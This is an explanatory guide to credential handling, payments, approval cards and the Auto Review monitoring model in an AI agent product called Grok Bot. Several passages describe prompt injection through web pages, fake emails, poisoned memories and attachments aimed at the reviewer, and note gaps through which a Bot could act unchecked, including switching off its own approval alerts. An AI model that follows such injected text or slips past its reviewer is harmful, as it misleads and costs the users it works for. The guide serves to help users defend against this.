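Vault takes the least effort because once the user has saved a login, a Bot can sign in without help during an overnight Routine. According to xAI's security page, the Bot can also see her saved contact details and which logins she has saved. A Bot that only sorts her email could therefore see which bank she uses, though not her password. Team Bots can't use Vault.

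McNeal (2026) reported on 22 October, in *1Password's new solution mitigates the security risks of AI agent account access*, that 1Password had launched a service for AI agents that would work with Grok Bot. When a Bot needs a login that isn't in Vault, it posts a card in the chat naming the website. The user opens 1Password from the card, chooses which logins to share and approves the request. 1Password then fills in the login in the cloud browser. If the agent creates a new account, 1Password saves the details in the user's own vault.

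Once a user shares a login, it stays available in later chats, and the Bot asks again only if 1Password stops allowing it. SpaceXSI tells users that they approve "each login", but they don't approve each sign-in. The new integration is still tighter than the older one, in which users shared a whole vault with Grok Bot. It offers only logins from the user's personal vault, not from vaults shared with other people. As of 12 November, SpaceXSI was still rolling it out, and it worked only with personal and family accounts.

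If neither store has the login, the Bot shows a Secure Form in the chat. The form isn't a chat message. A password typed in an ordinary message would be sent to the model as text and stay in the conversation. Grok Bot has a similar masked card for API keys, the long passwords that programs use to reach a service.

### Codes, passkeys and other checks

Many websites also require a one-time code, a short number that works only once. If the website emails the code, the Bot can read it in a connected Gmail or Outlook account, or in the Bots' own inbox. The model does see this code because it reads the email as text, but the risk is small because the code expires after a few minutes.

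The larger problem is that entering the right code no longer proves much about whether a person is signing in. Websites email these codes so that a stolen password isn't enough to get in. A Bot with a login in Vault and a connected mailbox has both the password and the code, so it can pass the check without a person's help. It can even get into accounts whose passwords the user never saved, because many websites will email a password reset link.

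A user who wants to stay involved can switch to codes from an app on her phone, if the website allows it. She shouldn't paste the code into the chat, but she can enter it in a Secure Form, if the Bot offers one, or take over and type it herself. According to McNeal, 1Password can also fill one-time codes without the agent seeing them.

The Bots' own inbox is mainly useful for new accounts. A Bot can sign up for a service with its own address and collect the verification code after the user agrees. Email from the last minute may not show up in the Bot's search yet, so the Bot may need to search again.

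Other checks leave Grok Bot with nothing to fill:

- A passkey replaces the password with a cryptographic key. The user's device or password manager uses the key to answer a challenge from the website and never sends the key itself.
- With single sign-on, an employee signs in to her company's identity provider, the system that confirms who its staff are, and can then open other services. xAI compares doing this on the cloud computer to enrolling a new laptop. The company's rules determine how long the sessions last, and it can end them by revoking her access at the identity provider.
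- A bank or website may want an approval on another device, a scan of a QR code or a confirmation that a person is present.

In these cases, the Bot asks for a Takeover. The user chooses "Take over" on the request, completes only the blocked step, chooses "I'm done" and tells the Bot to continue. SpaceXSI's sign-in guide doesn't explain whether Grok Bot stops taking screenshots while the user is in control. Websites usually show a password as dots, but they often leave a one-time code or card number readable.

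CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs, used to be on this list. In October, xAI still told users that the Bot should hand CAPTCHAs over to them. By 12 November, SpaceXSI listed only "a CAPTCHA it couldn't get past", so the Bot evidently tries to solve them first.

The Bot's cloud browser can use a hardware security key, such as a YubiKey, plugged into the user's desktop. The feature is on by default on macOS and Windows, but Grok Bot doesn't support it on Linux yet. The user has to approve every use, so unlike an emailed code, a hardware key still needs a person at each sign-in. This makes it a good choice for important accounts, although it doesn't protect a session that is already open.

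### What hiding a password protects

If the password is hidden from the model, the model can't repeat it in a message, a malicious web page can't trick the model into revealing it, and an outside model provider never receives it. If the user has the same password on other websites, those accounts are safer too.

But a website normally checks the password only at the start of a session. After that, the marketing manager's Bot can download a customer list or message her agency without knowing the password. Likewise, the leak of Shane Mac's finances could have happened without the Bot ever seeing his bank password.

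Some websites ask for the password again before a risky change, such as a new recovery address. This helps protect against a stranger who finds an unlocked laptop, but it may not stop a Bot, because Vault can fill in the password again. For an account like that, the user could leave the login out of Vault and use a Secure Form each time. This takes a minute longer, but the user would then know from the second password request that something unusual is happening.

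### Browser sessions and app tokens

When a Bot signs in through the browser, the session cookie stays on the cloud computer's disk. For a connected app, the user signs in to the service in her own browser, so her password never reaches the cloud computer. Cursor keeps the resulting authorization (OAuth) token on its servers.

The difference matters most if an attacker gains control of the cloud computer. An attacker who copies a session cookie can sometimes use it on another machine, without the password or a one-time code, until the session ends. They can't copy the app tokens, because those aren't on the computer. An attacker who can give the Bot instructions might still get it to use the connected apps, but only while they control the Bot.

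The user can also end an app's access by revoking its authorization in the service's own settings, as xAI recommends. Some services limit how long a connection lasts. Stripe, for example, ends each connection a fixed time after sign-in, no matter how often the Bot uses it.

Command-line credentials carry much the same risk as cookies because they are also stored on the cloud computer. If a service has a connected app, using the app is usually safer.

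### How the payment checkpoint moved

In Grok Bot's first weeks, a person had to handle the payment. The 2 September version of Cursor's guide for teams described the Bot as handing login, two-factor and payment steps to the user "rather than typing credentials". xAI's approvals guide had a similar rule on 23 October. By then, a Bot could fill in a login or a checkout address that the user had typed into a form, but it was supposed to give the user control of the computer for payment confirmations.

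By 31 October, Cursor's guide described Bots that filled in card details from Vault or a Secure Form, so the written rule probably changed in the last week of October. That date is rough because the two October texts come from different websites, which the company may have updated at different times. The product itself could have changed earlier.

In the current version of its approvals guide, dated 23 November, xAI states that a card saved in Vault "fills in at checkout without a separate approval each time". It advises users who want to approve every payment not to save the card.

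This removed a checkpoint that didn't depend on a model's judgment. In September, a Bot that followed a hidden instruction on a web page could fill a shopping cart, but the documented rule still required a person to pay. With a saved card, the purchase can go through unless Auto Review, which is also a model, stops it.

The user can add an "Ask first" rule for purchases, and any action that matches the rule always produces an approval card. However, the review model still has to recognize that a click is a purchase. Leaving the payment card out of Vault is more dependable because the Bot then has no card details to fill in.

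Many online shops keep a customer's card on file, so a Bot that is signed in to one of them may still be able to press "Buy now" without entering any card details. Someone who wants to approve every payment should remove their card from those shops as well, or at least write the "Ask first" rule.

There is a reasonable case for the change, since a Bot that reorders printer paper every month isn't much use if somebody has to type in a card number each time. People who get tired of takeovers may also start pasting their card details into the chat, which is worse. But xAI's guide still recommends requiring approval for purchases, and Grok Bot no longer requires it by default once a user saves her card.

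### Whether the Bot can see a saved card

SpaceXSI's November pages contradict each other on this point. On 12 November, both SpaceXSI's guide to computer use and xAI's security FAQ said that software fills in values from Vault without the model seeing them. The FAQ explicitly included cards in this.

The two newer pages, xAI's approvals guide and security page, both from 23 November, make an exception for chats in the Grok Bot app. The approvals guide says that in these chats a Bot can see a saved card's number and security code "so it can type them at checkout". Users should go by the newer pages and assume that the Bot can see the card. It isn't clear whether the product changed between the two dates or xAI corrected an earlier mistake.

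The exception applies only to saved cards. Grok Bot still hides saved passwords and anything the user types into a Secure Form. A card the user types into the form for one purchase is therefore better hidden than one saved in Vault, though most people would expect the opposite from the name "Vault".

Once the model has the card number, the protections for passwords no longer cover it. A malicious page could try to get the Bot to type the number into the wrong form or put it in a message. If an outside company's model is handling the task, the number may also reach that company.

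### One purchase, three ways

Suppose the marketing manager asks her Bot, in the Grok Bot app, to buy a standard conference ticket for $240. The Bot is already signed in to the ticket website. She has no "Ask first" rule, and neither Auto Review nor her bank interrupts the purchase. After sending the request, she has to take the steps below.

**With a card saved in Vault,** the Bot chooses the ticket, enters the card details, pays and reports back without her having to do anything. If it picks the $420 VIP pass by mistake, she finds out after the payment.

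**With a Secure Form,** her only step is to complete the form that the Bot shows in the chat when it reaches the checkout. She types in her card details, leaves "Securely save to Bot's vault" unchecked and submits the form. The next purchase will need a new form.

She can stop the purchase at the form, but the form is meant to collect her card details, whereas an approval card shows the proposed action. In her first message, she should therefore ask the Bot to state the ticket type and total before it requests her card details.

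**With a connected wallet,** the number of steps depends on the wallet and its settings. Grok Bot supports Link, X Money and Shop Pay, which works in stores that use Shopify. Link belongs to the payments company Stripe and has the best-documented process:

1. The Bot sends Link a request to spend $240.
2. Link notifies the manager, who checks the request and approves it on the web or in the Link app.
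3. Link gives the Bot a card number that works once.
4. The Bot pays with that number, and Link records the purchase.

The manager is needed only for the second step. Stripe can restrict the payment by amount, currency and merchant, so if she approves $240 and the restriction is in place, the Bot can't buy the VIP pass. When Stripe published *Giving agents the ability to pay* in April, a person had to review every request, and spending limits were still only planned. Link now also lets users approve a budget for the agent to spend, so if the manager has already approved one that covers the ticket, she doesn't have to do anything.

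| | Card saved in Vault | Secure Form, card not saved | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps after the request | None | One | One, or none within an approved budget |
| Card details the model can see | Number and security code | None | Possibly the one-time number |
| Spending limit | None in the security guides | None in the security guides | The approved amount or budget |
| What remains | The saved card | No card in Vault | The connected wallet and a record of the purchase |

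A bank can ask the cardholder to verify any purchase. When it does, the Bot gives her control of the computer. 1Password doesn't help here because it won't fill payment cards for a Bot.

For an occasional purchase, the Secure Form is the simplest way to keep a person involved. For regular small purchases, a budget in Link is safer than a card in Vault because a mistake can't cost more than the budget. If a shop doesn't accept the user's wallet and she doesn't want to fill in a form each time, she could save a prepaid card in Vault holding only as much money as she is willing to lose.

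## How Auto Review decides when to ask

Once a Bot has an open session and a saved card, Auto Review is often the only check that can stop a mistake before it takes effect. Auto Review lets most actions run without asking the user.

### From a proposed action to a decision

Suppose the marketing manager's Bot has finished drafting the change to November's budget and is about to type the new figure into the advertising platform. xAI doesn't publish the exact order of the checks, but its approvals guide describes roughly this process:

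1. The Bot proposes the action, which doesn't run yet.
2. Auto Review looks for a matching Custom Rule. If the manager has an "Ask first" rule about budget changes, she gets an approval card.
3. If she has no such rule, Auto Review compares the action with what she asked for in her own messages. She asked for a draft, and this action would change the live budget.
4. Auto Review lets the action run, makes the Bot wait for her approval or refuses the action.

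She will probably get a card here, but xAI doesn't promise one. If she had written "set November's search budget to $9,000", the same typing on the same page would match her request and probably go through.

xAI describes the last step in two ways, both dated 23 November. Its security page lists all three outcomes, while the approvals guide mentions only running the action or asking. Refusals may be rare, or they may come from the "built-in safety checks" that apply whatever the user's rules are. xAI doesn't list those checks. Users can't write a refusal themselves, because a Custom Rule can only ask or allow. Someone who never wants a Bot to delete a customer record can make it ask, and then has to decline each time.

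xAI doesn't publish the criteria for risk either, but the cards give some hints. A card can warn that an action can't be undone, changes sign-in or security settings, or shares data outside the chat. The review model presumably looks for all of these.

Email from the Bots' own address follows more definite rules. An email that the user requests in the chat goes out once Auto Review allows it. An email prompted by a Routine or an incoming message waits as a draft until the user presses Send. Forwarded messages always wait for approval, as do emails with an attachment that Auto Review can't fully read. xAI states these rules only for the Bots' own address, so they may not cover email that a Bot sends from the user's Gmail account.

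### What Auto Review checks and what it leaves out

xAI's security page lists five kinds of action that Auto Review covers:

- commands on the cloud computer
- calls to connected apps, such as posting a message in Slack
- computer use, such as clicking and typing on a website
- changes to Routines and to the events that start them
- delegation, in which a Bot hands work to a Cloud Agent or to a subagent, a helper that takes on part of a task

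Clicks are harder to judge than commands. A reviewer can read a command and see that it will delete a folder, but a click specifies only a point on the screen, and its effect depends on which button is there. Neither xAI nor Cursor explains whether Auto Review sees the screenshot, or whether it checks every click or only the start of a computer-use task.

When a Bot delegates a coding job to a Cloud Agent, the check comes at launch. Cloud Agents never ask the user to approve an action, according to Cursor's *Run Modes*, a guide to approvals in the company's code editor. Allowing the launch can therefore mean accepting the whole job without further questions.

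Auto Review doesn't check a Bot's saves to its memory or most settings changes. xAI gives these as examples, so there may be other actions it doesn't check.

The memory gap matters because a Bot chooses what to remember without asking. Suppose a web page gives a false billing address for the manager's agency and the Bot saves it. Weeks later, the manager asks the Bot to email the agency, and the Bot uses the false address. Auto Review is unlikely to stop the email because it matches her request. xAI doesn't explain whether a saved memory shows that it came from an outside page.

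On a desktop, users turn a Bot's notifications on or off by asking the Bot, according to Cursor's settings guide. These notifications also alert users when a Bot is waiting for them. If Auto Review doesn't check changes to this setting, a Bot that misunderstood a message could turn off the alerts for its own approval cards.

The list also omits the tool that fetches web pages without a browser, although the reviewer in Cursor's editor checks such fetches. A fetch can leak information because a web address can contain data. For example, if a Bot includes a customer's name in the address when it fetches a page from a stranger's website, the stranger receives that name. The approvals guide says Auto Review checks "each action", so it may cover the tool anyway.

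According to Cursor's guide for teams, in late October Team Bots ran without Auto Review in chats where nobody could answer an approval card, unless the company had enforced Auto Review. This was probably because an unanswered card would leave the Bot stuck. Refusing risky actions in those chats would have been safer.

### Why outside text does not count as a request

Grok Bot's built-in defense against prompt injection starts before a Bot proposes anything. When a Bot reads a web page, a result from an app or the output of a command, Grok Bot marks the text as untrusted data before giving it to the model. The mark is meant to make the model treat the text as information, not as instructions, but it doesn't block anything, so the model can still treat part of the text as an instruction.

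Auto Review can help when that happens. It considers what the user asked for in her own messages and doesn't count text from an email or a web page as her request. If the Bot follows the campaign note from the earlier example and tries to raise the daily limit, Auto Review should find no such request in the manager's messages, so the attacker would have to fool both models.

Auto Review works less well when the attacker wants something close to what the user asked for. Suppose a manager tells her Bot to send the October figures to an agency, and her inbox contains a fake email giving a new address for the agency. Sending the figures there would seem to match her request, so Auto Review would have to detect that the address came from a stranger. She can make this easier by typing the correct address in her request, so that any other recipient conflicts with it.

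The reviewer may also be open to manipulation. The rule about attachments implies that Auto Review reads them, and an attachment can contain hidden instructions for the reviewer. xAI acknowledges that its defenses reduce but don't eliminate the risk from malicious content.

Anthropic says that auto mode, a similar system for its Claude agents, also uses a separate program to scan web pages, files and other results before the agent reads them. If the text looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the program adds a warning. xAI's security page doesn't mention a comparable scan for individual users, though large companies can connect their own screening server.

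### Three ways to set a limit

If the manager doesn't want any Bot to contact her agency without asking her, she can say so in each request, tell a Bot to remember it, or write a Custom Rule.

| | Words in the request | A rule the Bot remembers | Custom Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | "Draft the email, but don't send it" | "From now on, never email the agency without approval" | "Ask first" before emailing the agency |
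| What it covers | The task at hand | Later work by that Bot | Later work by all her own Bots |
| What applies it | The Bot, with Auto Review as a second check | The Bot | Auto Review |
| Where she can check it | In the chat | Only by asking the Bot | In settings |
| How it can fail | She forgets to write it next time | The Bot doesn't save it or doesn't follow it | Auto Review doesn't recognize the action, or is off |

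xAI calls the limit in the request the strongest of its boundaries. It has one real advantage, which is that both models can use it. The Bot reads the instruction before it plans the work, and Auto Review can compare each action with it. It can also be very precise. In xAI's sample request, the Bot may draft a budget change but must show the current value, the new value and the expected effect before asking for approval.

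An "Ask first" rule is a stronger safeguard than an instruction in a request. The Bot can misread a request, and xAI promises a card for any action that matches a rule but not for one that goes against a request. The two work best together, because the rule still applies when the user writes a hurried message.

A remembered rule is the weakest of the three. Bots have separate memories, so a rule that the manager gives her reporting Bot doesn't apply to her inbox Bot. According to xAI's *Create and manage Bots*, a personal Bot has no screen that lists its memories, and the chat doesn't show every save. A Bot keeps its memories if she resets the conversation, but they are lost if she deletes the Bot.

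An older version of xAI's documentation told users to put "explicit safety boundaries in the Bot description". Personal Bots no longer have descriptions, and xAI now recommends backing up safety limits with approvals and Custom Rules instead of relying on the Bot's memory alone. Anyone who followed the old advice should ask the Bot what it remembers and turn any important limits into Custom Rules.

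### How Custom Rules combine

For each Custom Rule, the user chooses "Ask first" or "Allow automatically". She can have up to 20 rules of each kind, each up to 1,000 characters, or roughly 160 words. The rules now belong to her account and apply on all her devices. In September and part of October, Grok Bot stored them on one desktop, so a user with two desktops had to write them twice.

An action that matches an "Allow automatically" rule runs only if Auto Review finds no other reason to stop it. If the action also matches an "Ask first" rule, the "Ask first" rule applies, even when the "Allow automatically" rule is more specific.

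This can surprise people who expect a narrow rule to act as an exception to a broad one. Suppose the manager asks her Bot to email the weekly report to Priya, a colleague, and then to the agency. The results depend on how she has written her rules:

| Her rules | Email to Priya | Email to the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Allow automatically: "send emails for me". Ask first: "send an email to anyone outside my company" | Runs, unless Auto Review finds another reason to stop it | Card |
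| Ask first: "send any email". Allow automatically: "send the weekly report to Priya" | Card | Card |
| Ask first: "send any email, except the weekly report to Priya". Allow automatically: "send the weekly report to Priya" | Runs, unless Auto Review finds another reason to stop it | Card |

In the first row, the broad rule grants permission and the narrow one requires approval, so the narrow rule works as an exception. In the second, the broad rule requires approval and the narrow permission has no effect, so the manager would see a card every week and might conclude that Grok Bot was ignoring her rule. If an action keeps needing approval, xAI's *Troubleshooting* suggests looking for a matching "Ask first" rule, including any her company has added.

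The third row fixes the problem by putting the exception inside the "Ask first" rule. This should work because the rules are plain language, but the review model then has to recognize the weekly report and the right Priya. A short rule with no exceptions leaves less room for error but adds an extra card each week.

In the first row, "Send emails for me" also covers an email to the whole company, and the "Ask first" rule wouldn't stop it because every recipient is inside the company. xAI advises against broad permissions such as "allow everything in the browser", partly because websites change. Its example of a good permission covers one harmless command in one folder.

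Users can also create permissions without opening the settings. If the manager chooses "Always allow" on an approval card, the Bot carries out the action and saves an "Allow automatically" rule for similar ones. She should read the saved rule, since xAI doesn't explain how widely it defines "similar". A card that comes from an "Ask first" rule has a button for editing the rule instead of "Always allow", so she can't cancel her own safeguard with one hasty click.

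If a user already has 20 "Allow automatically" rules, choosing "Always allow" replaces the oldest one. The action that rule covered may then start producing cards again. This is a nuisance but not dangerous, and the user's "Ask first" rules stay in place. Users face a greater risk if they fill the list with permissions they approved in a hurry and never look at again.

### What happens when Auto Review is off

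Auto Review is on by default. Unless their company requires Auto Review, users can turn it off with a single switch in the general settings on a desktop or in the phone app. When it is off, the Bot runs actions without checking them first. Grok Bot also hides the Custom Rules and stops using them, but keeps them in case the user turns Auto Review back on.

Turning Auto Review off removes the user's "Ask first" rules as well as the model's judgment. A user who turns it off to stop approval cards for harmless commands also stops getting one before a bank transfer. It would be better to leave Auto Review on and allow those commands with a narrow rule.

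Limits in the user's requests and in the Bot's memory remain, but only the Bot applies them. The separate setting for commands on the user's own machine still applies. xAI says the built-in safety checks apply whatever the user's rules are, but doesn't say whether they apply when the switch is off.

The documentation is confusing because the meaning of "enforcement" changed. In early September, Cursor wrote that it had enabled enforcement for all users, which meant only that the checks were running. Each person could still turn Auto Review off. By late October, "Enforce Auto-review" was the name of a switch, off by default, that lets large companies stop their staff from turning Auto Review off.

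Both meanings still appear in November's documentation. xAI's security FAQ of 12 November describes what Auto Review checks "with enforcement on", which could suggest that people without a company lock get no checks. The approvals guide of 23 November says that Auto Review is on by default. The FAQ's phrase is probably left over from September, and the default for individual users seems to have stayed the same throughout.

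### What the companies have not published

Neither Cursor nor SpaceXSI has published which model runs Auto Review in Grok Bot, how risky an action must be to produce a card, or how often the model is wrong. They also don't explain how far back in a conversation Auto Review looks for the user's request. It isn't clear, for example, whether a message from the manager approving a budget change in October could help justify another change in November.

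xAI calls the reviewer "independent", which could mean a model from another developer or a second copy of the model doing the work. Two copies of one model would probably share some blind spots, so a web page that fools the Bot might fool its reviewer too.

Cursor is more open about the reviewer in its code editor, also called Auto-review, which runs on Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite with Anthropic's Haiku as a backup. Anthropic also names the model behind its own reviewer, which was Sonnet 4.6 when it described the system. There is no obvious reason why Grok Bot's customers should know less about their reviewer than users of Cursor's code editor know about theirs.

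The editor's reviewer may resemble the one in Grok Bot, but neither company says they are the same. Gomes and McPeak explain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* how Cursor built the editor's version. They wanted a small model because each reviewed action has to wait for its answer. The model can open files before deciding, since the safety of running a script depends on its contents.

To test Auto Review, Cursor took about 12 hours of its own developers' sessions, removed repeated actions and labeled 6,122 examples. It also added artificial cases for rarer dangers, such as an agent that reads secrets or follows untrusted instructions. Cursor didn't report how many dangerous cases the model missed.

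### The case for and against a model as reviewer

The main argument for using a model is that people don't read constant approval requests carefully. Gomes and McPeak argue that asking too often is itself a safety problem, because users start to approve without thinking. Users are more likely to pay attention to a reviewer that rarely asks.

The editor's early figures suggest that a model can keep interruptions low. The model blocked about 4% of the actions it reviewed, and about 7% of chats had at least one interruption. Some large customers had previously seen roughly 40% of actions blocked. A block in the editor doesn't always reach the user, because the reviewer first explains its objection to the agent, which can often find a safer way to do the job.

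These figures show that the editor's reviewer rarely interrupts users, but they don't show whether its decisions are correct, since a reviewer that allowed every action would never interrupt anyone. The figures also come from programming, where many risky actions are commands that a model can read in full. They may not apply to Grok Bot, which spends much of its time clicking through websites.

The second argument is that a model can judge an action in context. A fixed list can require approval for every email, but it can't easily distinguish an email the user requested from one prompted by instructions on a web page. Auto Review can try to make that distinction. This fits SpaceXSI's wider aim of having people supervise the product less, which requires more automated checking. xAI's *Designing Grok Bot for a world of persistent agents* (2026) explains that the company made the cloud computer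 less prominent on screen because a prominent one encouraged people to supervise it.

Cursor warns that the model reviewing actions in its editor can allow an action the user would have blocked, or block one the user would have allowed. When Gomes and McPeak's team ran the same test case repeatedly, the model sometimes allowed it six times and blocked it four times. The team took this as a sign that the instructions were unclear and tightened them. If Grok Bot's reviewer behaves similarly, it might produce a card for a purchase on Monday and let the same purchase through without one on Tuesday.

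Users of the editor can avoid this uncertainty by choosing a mode in which only actions on a fixed list run without approval. Grok Bot's settings for individuals have no such mode. They only let users turn Auto Review on or off and write rules for the model to interpret. xAI recommends using Auto Review alongside accounts with limited permissions, whose limits apply however the model interprets the situation.

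The user also can't inspect Auto Review's judgment. She sees the actions it refers to her, but an action it wrongly allows produces no card, so she may learn of the mistake only from its effects. She can test an "Ask first" rule by asking a Bot to do something harmless that should match it, such as sending her an email. If no card appears, she knows to rewrite the rule. A card shows only that the rule worked once, for a request she worded to match it.

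## Answering approval requests and supervising unattended work

An approval card lets the user stop one action before it happens. It has no effect on anything the Bot did earlier, and if the Bot started the work without her, the card may expire before she sees it.

### What to check on a card

A card shows the operation the Bot would carry out and its inputs. xAI advises users to check the target, the scope and the values. If the marketing manager gets a card for a budget change, the target is the campaign, which is easy to get wrong when several have similar names. The scope is how much the change covers, such as one campaign or the whole account, and the values are the budget figures. She can't tell from the new figure alone whether the budget is going up or down, so she should ask for the current figure when she first makes the request.

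On a phone, she has to tap the card to see the full request and all the buttons.

Some cards carry one of the warnings described earlier, for example that an action can't be undone. xAI doesn't promise a warning on every irreversible action, so a card without one isn't necessarily safe to approve.

If a user can't tell what an action would do, xAI advises asking the Bot for a plain-language explanation or a draft. Any new message in a chat, including this question, closes the approval cards open there, so the Bot then has to propose the action again. This takes a minute but is better than guessing.

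A connect card, which leads to an app's sign-in page, can appear in the same chat as an approval request. Signing in has a wider effect than approving a request, because it lets every Bot on the user's account use the app.

### What each button does

The main buttons worked as follows on 23 November:

| Button | What the Bot does now | Rule saved | What happens later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow once | Carries out the action | None | A similar action may produce another card |
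| Always allow | Carries out the action | "Allow automatically" for similar actions | Similar actions run unless Auto Review finds a reason to stop them |
| Deny | Doesn't carry out the action | None | The Bot doesn't try it or ask about it again until the user sends another message |

A card for a terminal command has "Allow" and "Skip" instead, and a card from an "Ask first" rule has "Allow" and "Not now". xAI describes these as different labels, so "Skip" and "Not now" presumably work like "Deny". If Grok Bot has no rule to suggest, the card doesn't offer "Always allow".

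xAI doesn't limit which message ends a refusal. If the manager denies a budget change and then asks for a chart, the Bot may propose the change again. She can make this less likely by adding "leave the budget alone this month" to her next message. It also isn't clear whether a refusal covers other ways to get the same result, such as changing the budget on the website after she refused the change through a connected app.

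SpaceXAI recommends "Allow once" over "Always allow" for actions that involve accounts, money or shared resources. For a monthly payment, checking each charge is worth answering another approval card.

### How harm can come before the card

Suppose the manager asks a Bot to remove duplicates from a shared contact list and email the list to her agency.

1. The Bot deletes 40 rows that it takes for duplicates. Auto Review lets it, because she asked for this.
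2. Some of those rows were different people with the same name.
3. A colleague uses the list to send out event invitations, and those people don't get one.
4. The Bot tries to email the list, and an approval card appears.

The card describes the email, and the recipient and attachment are the ones she asked for. Even if she notices the missing names and presses "Deny", she stops only the email. She still has to restore the rows and apologize to the people who weren't invited.

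An "Ask first" rule for deleting data should have produced a card before the first step. She could also have told the Bot to work on a copy and mark the duplicates without removing them. A checkpoint works best before the first change that would be hard to reverse, which may come well before the Bot contacts anyone.

### Drafts, orders and phone calls

By default, a Bot shows the user an editable draft before sending an email or Slack message, according to xAI's *Message and collaborate*, updated on 12 November. She can check the recipients, change the text and press "Send" or "Discard". If a file attached to a Gmail or Outlook draft changes before she presses "Send", Grok Bot sends nothing and shows her the draft again. This is useful on a shared computer, where another Bot could overwrite the file.

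She can turn drafts off for one Bot by choosing "Disable drafts for Bot", and that Bot then sends its messages directly unless Auto Review stops them. It isn't clear whether Slack drafts were already the default when a Bot posted Shane Mac's finances. A draft would have let him see the audit before his colleagues did.

Email from the Bots' own address follows a stricter rule. Messages that the user didn't request in chat wait as drafts, and SpaceXSI offers no option to send them unattended. A digest that a Routine writes from that address therefore won't reach anyone while the user is on vacation. If the Routine uses her Gmail account instead and she has disabled drafts, the digest could apparently go out with Auto Review as the only check.

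Shopping in the chat has its own checkpoint. When the user decides to buy something a Bot has found, the Bot sends an order card with the items, delivery address and total, and the user has to press the pay button. xAI doesn't promise this card when a Bot checks out on an ordinary website, so the manager might not have seen one before the Bot bought the wrong conference ticket.

Bots can also phone businesses in the United States. Before each call, the user sees who the Bot will call and chooses "Call" or "Cancel". During the call, she can read a live transcript and hang up, which lets her supervise the Bot more closely than a single approval would.

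### What starts a Bot without the user

Routines can start on a schedule or after an event. xAI's *Skills and routines*, updated on 19 November, lists events in Slack, GitHub and three other tools that software teams use, emails sent to the Bots' own address, and webhooks. A webhook is a web address that another program can call to start a Routine. The caller needs a secret key and can include data, which the Bot receives along with the Routine's instruction. Anyone who gets the key can therefore start the Routine and give the Bot text to read.

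New email doesn't wake a Bot unless a Routine watches for it. The user can accept mail from anyone, from certain addresses or from a whole domain, but can't filter by subject. By default, the sender also has to pass standard authentication checks. These help catch forged addresses, but a message from a supplier's hacked mailbox would probably pass.

A Slack trigger can respond to a mention of the Bot, a certain phrase, the user's reaction to a message, or every message. xAI recommends watching for something specific in one channel. A Routine that starts on every message in a busy channel exposes the Bot to more people's messages, which could mislead it, and can use up a week's allowance in a day.

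A Bot can also wake another Bot by sending it a message. The second Bot starts working and may reply later. No setting prevents this. The user can tell her Bots to ask her first and to remember that rule, but she has to rely on them to follow it. She may also have a primary Bot, which, according to xAI, checks in with her on its own and coordinates the others. A single Routine can therefore start several Bots working before she opens the app.

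Some Routines are easy to forget, such as the one the Bot sets up to watch for a sold-out product when the user chooses "Notify me".

### Why a test run does real work

The "Test" button runs a Routine immediately on the real websites, files and connected apps. If the manager tests a Routine that adjusts advertising budgets, the test can change a live budget. She can avoid this by using a campaign with no money in it, or by having the Routine stop after writing a recommendation. A test also uses some of her weekly allowance.

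For Routines without a "Test" button, xAI suggests asking the Bot to do the same work once in chat with safe inputs, then checking the first scheduled run. That run may be almost a day away, since a daily 8:00 Routine created at 8:05 first runs the next morning.

Users can also teach a Bot by demonstrating a task in the cloud browser for up to ten minutes. The Bot turns the recording into a skill, a reusable set of instructions that a Routine can follow. This saves writing out every step, but the recording doesn't capture the user's reasons. If a manager mentally checks a figure against a contract before clicking "Save", the recording shows only the click. xAI tells users to add decision rules and approval limits before they schedule the skill.

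### When a card expires

A card from work that the user started in a chat has no time limit. A card from a Routine, an incoming message or other background work expires after 30 minutes. In October's version of the same guide, xAI set that limit at about 10 minutes. Under both rules, the action doesn't run after the card expires.

A card also closes early if a new message arrives in the chat or the user's Auto Review settings change. Someone who responds to a card by writing a better rule in the settings will then have to ask the Bot to try again.

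Suppose the manager has a Routine that compares advertising spending with her plan every weekday at 8:00 and adjusts a budget if necessary. One morning, Auto Review refers the adjustment to her.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 8:00 | The Routine starts. The Bot reads the campaign reports and updates her spreadsheet. |
| 8:05 | The Bot tries to change a budget. A card appears in the chat, and the sidebar shows "Needs attention". |
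| 8:15 | Under October's rule, the card expires at about this time. |
| 8:35 | Under November's rule, the card expires. |
| 9:00 | She opens the chat and finds an updated spreadsheet, an unchanged budget and a card marked "Expired". |

The longer limit would have helped if she had looked at 8:25, but at 9:00 she is too late under either rule. She can ask the Bot to try again. Her message starts new work from the chat, so the next card should wait for her.

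The Bot may then repeat steps that it finished at 8:00. If it adds new rows to the spreadsheet instead of replacing the existing ones, the day's spending will appear twice. xAI recommends designing Routines so that they are safe to repeat, which matters more when cards can expire halfway through a job.

The expired card may also have a button labeled "Always allow next time", which saves a rule but doesn't carry out the missed action. If she presses it, tomorrow's budget change may go through while she is still at breakfast. xAI's troubleshooting guide suggests "Always allow" for trusted actions to avoid expired cards. For a budget change, moving the Routine to 9:00, when she is at her desk, would be safer.

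Expiry also helps prevent approvals based on old data. If she had started the same work from the chat at 8:00 and gone to a meeting, the card would still be open at 9:00, but its figures would be almost an hour old. Before approving a card that has waited a long time, she should ask the Bot to check the data again.

Notifications can help her answer in time, but she has to turn them on for each Bot. If she is using the desktop app on a Mac or Windows computer, the alert goes there first, and her phone gets one about three minutes later if she hasn't opened the Bot. In this example, the phone alert would arrive at about 8:08, with 27 minutes left. According to xAI, hiding a Bot from the sidebar stops the phone alert. Hiding doesn't pause the Bot's Routines, so a hidden Bot can keep working while its cards expire without her seeing them.

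### Who can answer in a shared chat

When several people talk to the same Bot, the person who made the request answers the card:

| Where the card appears | Who can answer | Choices |
|---|---|---|
| A teammate's own chat with a Team Bot | That teammate | The usual buttons |
| A Slack thread | The person who asked | Allow once, Deny or View details |
| A group chat | The person whose message the Bot is answering | No "Always allow" |

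In a group chat, only the requester can approve or deny an action, and everyone else sees whose answer the Bot is waiting for. This stops a colleague from approving something the requester didn't want, but a colleague who spots a mistake can't press "Deny" and has to alert the requester instead. The rule is recent or newly documented, since on 12 November xAI still wrote that approval requests didn't appear in group chats.

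A written answer is a better way to approve an action in a conversation than a thumbs-up, because it leaves less doubt about what the person meant. Cursor also advises against relying on a reaction alone for a decision that affects safety.

As of 12 November, Team Bots still ran without Auto Review in chats where nobody could answer an approval card, unless the company enforced Auto Review. SpaceXAI doesn't list these chats, but they may include Slack conversations with people who have no linked account. Only the Enterprise plan lets a company enforce Auto Review, so a small company on the Teams plan can't require it in these chats, but it can give its Team Bots accounts with limited permissions.

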